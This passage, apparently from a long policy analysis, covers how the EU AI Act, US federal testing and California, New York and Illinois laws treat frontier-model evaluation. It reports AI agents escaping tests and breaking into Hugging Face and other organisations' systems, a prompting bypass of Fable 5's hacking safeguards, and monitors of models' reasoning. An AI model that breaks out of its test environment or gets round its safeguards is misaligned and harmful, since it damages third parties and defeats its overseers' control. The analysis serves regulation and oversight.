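The Commission has also drawn on the AI Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office on evaluation methods and on which models carry systemic risk, and can warn of new risks, according to the Commission. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how far people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Virkkunen told the members about incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta as well as at OpenAI, Anthropic and independent evaluators, Punto Informatico reports.

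The experts worried that leading developers were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, they also said that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives.

If a simple majority of its members agree, the panel can also issue an alert that allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model or request measures, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. The panel cannot order these steps itself. An alert must include the relevant facts and a justification.

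### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Well before these incidents, people were asking how far the AI Act applies during development (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*). The difficulty comes from two exemptions in Article 2. One covers models that a developer builds and puts into service only for scientific research (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The other covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Under Recital 25 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), this second exemption includes "product-oriented" work, so a company does not lose it by intending to sell the result.

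Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never anticipated agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been "put into service". He has a strong case on the ordinary meaning of the words, because a company puts a product into service by supplying it for use, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when it lost control of a test.

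But the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. If that release included the EU, OpenAI had duties for that model whatever the purpose of the test. According to OpenAI, however, the research model drove the main intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, so the Commission's clearest legal claim may concern the less important model.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

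This argument makes practical sense, since people harmed by a model do not care whether its developer was still testing it, but the Act's text supports it less clearly. The exemption ends when a company markets a model or puts it into service, and an effect on other people's systems is neither. The Act mentions effects on the EU market when it defines systemic risk, but that definition describes what a provider must guard against, not when the Act begins to apply. The official's test would also make liability depend partly on luck. If two developers ran equally careless tests, only the one whose model reached a European company would be liable.

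A different argument starts from Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk. KultureGeek notes that these include assessing and reducing risks from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, the breach is the developer's failure to foresee and prevent the escape, so the Commission does not have to show that anyone put the escaped agent into service.

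Other parts of the rules support this reading. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and the Code of Practice calls for evaluations during development. Neither would make much sense if the Act covered nothing that happens before release.

OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that an exemption from the whole Act also covers Article 55, and that "risks from development" means flaws that arise during development and harm people after release. A company also might not count as the provider of a research model that it never intends to place on the market. The Commission would then have to tie its case to models that the company does sell. The Article 55 argument therefore looks stronger for released models than for purely internal ones.

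Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, argues that the Act could also apply to internal models once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use the system's output. This reading might cover some of the internal use described in Anthropic's October report, but arguably not a model that staff are only testing.

The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened when providers already had duties but the Commission could not yet impose fines, so the companies could argue against a penalty for that period. The Commission could avoid this problem by examining whether their risk assessments were still inadequate after 2 August.

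### Dangerous tests and incriminating records

A duty to test for dangerous abilities creates risks, because the tests that best draw out those abilities are also more hazardous. The Code of Practice calls for tests with realistic tools and minimal safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did. But testing with those safeguards on would have shown less about what the models can do.

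Outside evaluators add to the problem, although the code requires them for good reason. Each one needs an environment secure enough to hold a model with reduced safeguards, and a weakness at one firm can affect several developers, as happened with the tests at Irregular.

Developers can make tests safer by cutting off internet access, but real attackers have it, so a model's score may then understate the danger. Monitoring involves less of a trade-off. OpenAI had a system for checking models' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The Commission's question about monitoring matters because this protection depends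 on people being able to follow what a model is doing.

The incidents also show that a regulator may learn little from a score. The break-in at Hugging Face did not improve the models' results on ExploitGym, yet it was better evidence of their ability to attack real systems than the benchmark was. The random samples in a Model Report might not reveal such incidents either. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, so a regulator who read five samples from each evaluation would probably have missed them.

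Only a search of the full records revealed Anthropic's incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. The same records can now serve as evidence against the company. OpenAI's published account is similarly useful to an investigator, because in it the company acknowledges that early signs should have led to a faster response and that important safeguards were not running.

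In the United States, a legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the claim is completely without merit. Bot Mutiny cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies.

This gives developers a reason to look less closely or write less down. The code limits the latter by requiring them to keep detailed records of evaluations for years, but that duty does not make anyone search the records. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories include members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They call for the Commission to go beyond information requests and use its full powers where necessary. They also want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself, because the most demanding duties still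 depend on what providers declare.

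## Federal testing in the United States

No US federal law requires AI developers to evaluate their models or get permission before releasing them. Developers give the government access for testing by agreement. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models already on the market, and White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI released that model to the public only after more government testing.

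A legally voluntary test can still determine whether a model is released, because the government has other powers over AI developers. It can restrict their exports, and it is a customer they all want to keep. A developer that wants to refuse a test therefore has to consider how officials might respond.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30.

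CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 to evaluate their models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. CAISI has no power of its own to stop a release, and *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary and civilian.

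In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. The testing continued, but the public now learns less from it.

### The June order and the August framework

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, deals with one dangerous ability, hacking. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides which models meet the threshold.

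Whether the order covers a model therefore depends on a test result, whereas the EU's AI Act relies mainly on training computation. A developer can count its own training operations but can't run a classified test, so it has to ask the government whether its model is covered. As Tillipman points out, the government can also assess any model under the order, whether or not its developer volunteers.

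The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. The partners would use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait more than 30 days. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days.

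Under section 3(c), these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. But the order leaves intact any authority that other laws give to government departments, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against a model, and it did so ten days later. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disputes a designation has no remedy under it.

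According to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, a White House official said that the government had completed the framework by its August deadline and talks on next steps were under way. The administration did not publish the framework. In November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check what the benchmark measures, how hard the testers try to elicit a model's full ability, or how they chose the threshold.

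### How government contracts could make the test compulsory

Tillipman expects the framework to become binding through government purchasing. An agency could refuse bids based on untested models. It could also rate such bids lower, which may change companies' behaviour before anyone announces a requirement. Few agencies can assess a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, so they have good reason to rely on a central test. CAISI already supports evaluations for USAi, the platform where federal agencies try out AI tools.

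FedRAMP, a federal security programme for cloud services, followed a similar path. It began as guidance to agencies and soon became a practical requirement for selling them those services. Congress later wrote it into law.

A developer with no government contract can also face this pressure. Suppose a software company wants to sell an agency a tool for processing benefit claims that runs on the developer's model. If the agency prefers tested models, the software company will ask the developer to have the model tested or choose a different one.

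This is a forecast, and the earlier programmes had a public standard. A losing bidder can challenge the terms of a tender, but probably not the classified benchmark behind them. Tillipman accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers would otherwise tune their models to them. But she wants CAISI to publish the general method and accredit outside assessors, and the NSA to contribute classified information about threats.

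### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

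On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on one company privately and immediately. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip exports to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never before used one to control access to an AI model.

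The government published no test results. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the government's letter referred to an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally.

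*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two conflicting accounts the public had to rely on. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

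This comparison is good evidence about marginal risk. If a Chinese model can do the same work, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence does little to prevent that work. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. A skilled attacker might have gotten more out of Fable 5 by building on the same method. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities.

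The dispute over Fable 5 was therefore mainly about its safeguards. Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break them. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Amazon's finding is consistent with that, since a narrow bypass can exist without a universal one. The finding does little to explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards.

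In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and cited CAISI. Other departments had not conducted a review, and Kessler said the law did not require one.

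CAISI's findings from before the letter are not public. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own evaluator thought well of the original safeguards, whose weakness had apparently led to the ban.

Four members of Congress from both parties had asked in a letter on 18 June which technical evaluations supported the decision, who had carried them out, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

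The members also asked what would restore access and who would decide. In practice, Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June Lutnick sent a letter allowing approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The letter cited safeguards against diversion and mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

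Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June after an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more coding requests that are harmless, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 harder to use for defensive security. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for testing. CAISI could test the filter, but the promises about future models did not make Fable 5 safer, so the models' return may have depended on more than their risk.

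On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later.

The legal difficulty is whether using a model on Anthropic's servers counts as an export. The weights stay on the servers, and the user sees only the answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which BIS advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks it now.

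The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak because engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the export rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein thinks the department's position is at least plausible, because "technology" in the rules includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might contain such information. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

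### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during this phase. CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July.

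OpenAI published much more about GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities than the government had about Fable 5. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the model, the largest of three versions, as OpenAI's most capable yet for cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, it was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below "Critical", the company's own threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

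These results do not explain the government's request. OpenAI warned that no benchmark captures every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. But it also said that it was starting with a limited preview because the government had asked, and that such a process should not become permanent. CAISI's results remained private, so outsiders cannot tell whether its tests found something that OpenAI had to fix or only confirmed what OpenAI had already reported.

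It is also unclear who made the decision. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a source said the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", but that a White House official denied any approval. The government had only made a request, so OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. The company could refuse, or keep talking to officials until they stopped objecting. Customers who were left out had even less to challenge.

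The order's 30-day access period is tied to a planned release, so it gives the government no particular opportunity to examine a model that its developer never meant to release, such as the OpenAI model that led the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Does this amount to licensing?

OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its newest products. Critics from different political camps think the government now licenses frontier models in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, cites an earlier prediction that the June order would lead to compulsory approval, and treats both cases as confirmation. The progressive Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that no single step creates a licence, but that the steps together let the government decide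 which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

The government responds that developers are free to choose. "No such permission is required or granted," the White House official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. In its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House contrasts this cooperation with what it calls the "top-down" regulation of the Biden administration.

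The official is right that OpenAI would not have breached the order by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But Kessler weakened this defence in his July testimony. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the order. A company that hears this from the head of export control has good reason to treat a request as a requirement.

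Still, the process in these cases was less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria, application, deadline or reasoned decision that they could contest, all of which a licensing system normally has. Both cases came before the August framework was ready, so they can't show how it works. In June the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

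Selective treatment makes abuse easier. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's models, and some observers suspected that the June letter was retaliation. The Center for American Progress worries that, under a secret system, a president could favour a company in which his family has invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It does not allege that either has happened.

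Despite the argument about licensing, both the Center for American Progress and Anthropic accept that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. Anthropic wants a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Both object to how the government used its power, and above all to the lack of a known standard for the evidence.

Anthropic is drafting a possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. A shared scale would have required each side to explain its score, but it would not have settled the argument, since the government might have scored the technique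 differently.

### What Congress could make of a test result

According to Rasser, officials faced two separate problems in June, because the government had neither an evaluator whose findings both sides would trust nor a law designed for acting on such findings. A better-funded CAISI would solve only the first problem. New powers without a credible evaluator would let officials make more decisions based on disputed evidence.

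He proposes a statutory agency that would review models for 30 days before release and match its response to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring. A highly dangerous ability with weak safeguards would justify temporary restrictions. If told of an acute threat, the agency could check the claim within 72 hours, issue a temporary order, and then publish a written decision within 30 days. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's technique is right, Fable 5 would have needed a fix under this proposal but could have stayed on the market.

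Critics of such an agency expect industry to capture it or politicians to control it, and doubt that anyone can evaluate a frontier model in three days. Rasser replies that a private report from one company already set off the June shutdown, and that the emergency review would check one specific claim against earlier tests of the same model. His second point holds only if the agency has done those earlier tests well.

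By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in the effect a test result would have.

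Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer with a good test result could not point to a federal standard it had met. A bad result could still help the government justify blocking a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers would need a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Test results would be part of the case for approval. Doubts about a test would count against the developer, which could not release the model until the regulator was satisfied.

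The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see dangerous behaviour long before a release, including in research models that never go on sale. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so evaluation records could become evidence in lawsuits. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would need tests that reliably measure growth from one model to the next. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

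Anthropic has also written a draft bill, separate from the three proposals from members of Congress. It includes thresholds of harm, registered evaluators and reports within 72 hours. The government would need a court order before halting a model, whereas in June the Commerce Department acted first and left others to sue. In court, an evaluation would be evidence that the developer could dispute.

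That would protect developers from a decision based on a verbal description of a jailbreak, but it would slow the government's response to a real threat unless the court could act within hours. Rasser's temporary order would work better in an emergency, but it lets officials take a model away from its users before anyone independent has checked the evidence.

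## State laws on testing and auditing: California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed no law on testing frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Illinois will also require them to undergo audits. California's law was the first of the three, and it doesn't require any particular test.

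### What SB 53 makes developers disclose

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents, but their public report on a model need only cover basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

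The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
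- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model). This is a version of marginal risk that compares the model only with sources such as books and websites. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that rival models could find the same software vulnerabilities, but that argument would not fit this exclusion.

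A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, and how it uses third parties to check its work. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

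The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months. This duty can cover a research model that the company never sells, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such a model.

SB 53 does not specify a test, a level of elicitation or a score that a model must reach. Developers choose their own thresholds and need no approval before a release. They must describe their approach and report what they did, but they don't have to hire outside evaluators. The law gives no official the power to test a model. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

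The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company that promises that outside biologists will test every new model breaks the law if it skips the test once, while a competitor that promises only to "consider" outside testing can skip it every time. This gives developers a reason to promise little, although the law limits this by requiring frameworks to address ten topics and by banning materially misleading statements.

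The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have these duties, and far below the EU's maximum fine.

### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The case for a law as modest as SB 53 is that legislators do not yet know enough to write a stricter one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. The state trusts developers to design their own tests and safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they find. Public bodies then verify those claims.

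Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also argue that early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, will shape the state's approach for years.

The plan works only if developers' disclosures are comparable, and SB 53 does little to make them so. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but each developer picks its own tests. If one developer reports that its model broke into 12 of 20 practice networks and another reports a score of 60% on a set of hacking questions, a legislator cannot tell which model is more dangerous.

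The means of verification are also limited. The most useful may be whistleblower protection, because employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents often know whether a published summary matches the test results. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority.

Incident reports are another source of evidence, but California's law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Most of its categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI could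 argue that it had nothing to report. California might then learn about the most informative incidents only when a developer chooses to publish them.

Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

California's next two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the people who check developers' claims. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, told CBS News that industry could not simply "grade its own homework" (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

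Both laws use the term "covered AI audit", which the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" for an AI system or model that are "necessary for compliance with state law". It is therefore an audit of a company more than an evaluation of a model. An auditor might check whether a developer ran the biology tests it promised in its framework, because SB 53 requires the developer to keep that promise. A laboratory that only measures how well a model answers questions about viruses is arguably not doing a covered audit, so the new rules might not apply to it.

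A version of the definition from earlier in 2026, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, also included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". In August, legislators removed the plan for such standards and a proposed state commission on AI safety.

SB 813 lets California's Government Operations Agency designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028 and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Its grounds for suspending an IVO must include conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity. The incidents in tests built by Irregular show why an evaluator's security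 matters.

Becoming an IVO is voluntary, but registration is not. AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. A registered auditor must follow these rules on independence:

- It may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though a reasonable fee for the audit is allowed.
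- It may not audit its own work, such as a safety process that it designed for the same company.
- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months.
- People working on the audit may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while it is under way.

An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor can start negotiating a job with the company the day after finishing the audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's standards.

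The audit report must give the scope, the results and the evidence behind them, and suggest remedies for any failings where appropriate. It must also cover whether the company followed its own safety protocols and what the auditor could not examine. This last requirement is valuable because a clean report means little if the company withheld the most capable version of its model. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company, so the public and the state may never see it.

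### What an audit is worth in court

Neither law requires developers to buy an audit. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit, or hiring an IVO, a condition of developing or operating AI in California. A developer's main legal incentive to get an audit is the effect it might have if someone later sues the developer for harm.

This incentive was much stronger in the original bill. The 2025 version would have let private bodies certify models, according to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

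The final law gives an audit less weight. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a court can consider the audit and still find the developer negligent. A law firm, in a summary published by Mondaq, calls the exact meaning of that phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

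An audit could also count against a developer. An auditor might report that a company never tested whether its model's refusals survive simple rephrasing. If the company released the model anyway and someone used such a rephrasing to cause harm, the report would help the victim show that the company knew about the weakness. An audit might matter in a case like the one California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. SB 813 came too late to help either side much in that case, because the agency is still working on the scheme.

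### Executive Order N-9-26 and its expert group

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. Mondaq reports that the agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. The registry must also open in 2027, but Mondaq inconsistently gives the deadline as 1 May and 1 December.

The order also asked for recommendations on stricter measures. Four experts advised on them: Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; Rob Reich of Stanford University; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Newsom presented the results in Washington on 18 November.

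Under SB 53, a developer decides what to test and summarises the results itself. The recommendations would replace much of this trust with compulsory checks. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures. They would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

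One proposal would let officials order the emergency shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift it when the danger passes. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

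These conditions would have helped Anthropic when federal officials made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the proposal doesn't specify what kind of evidence is compelling. A high score on a hacking test shows what a model could do, but hardly shows that a catastrophe is imminent. An official would probably also need evidence from outside the test, such as an attack in progress or a model that its developer can't stop. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down.

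The group would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require developers to report more kinds of incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would require measuring how much of the work a model does itself, and computation is at best a rough measure of that.

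None of this is binding without new legislation. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### New York's disclosures and Illinois's audits

Singer and colleagues count the New York and Illinois laws among the frameworks that California's SB 53 inspired. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers.

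Illinois will require outside audits, whereas California will only regulate the auditors that developers choose to hire. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

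Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. An annual audit can catch a developer that publishes a good framework and ignores it, but it is less useful when the developer follows a poor framework. For example, if a framework calls for a single easy benchmark of biological knowledge, an auditor who checks only compliance will find that the company ran the benchmark, even if the result reveals little about the danger.

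The audits are also yearly, but developers release models more often, so a developer could pass in January and release a much more capable model in March. SB 53 complements the audits by requiring a report with each new model, but only the audits involve a compulsory outside check.

### When the developer pays its evaluator

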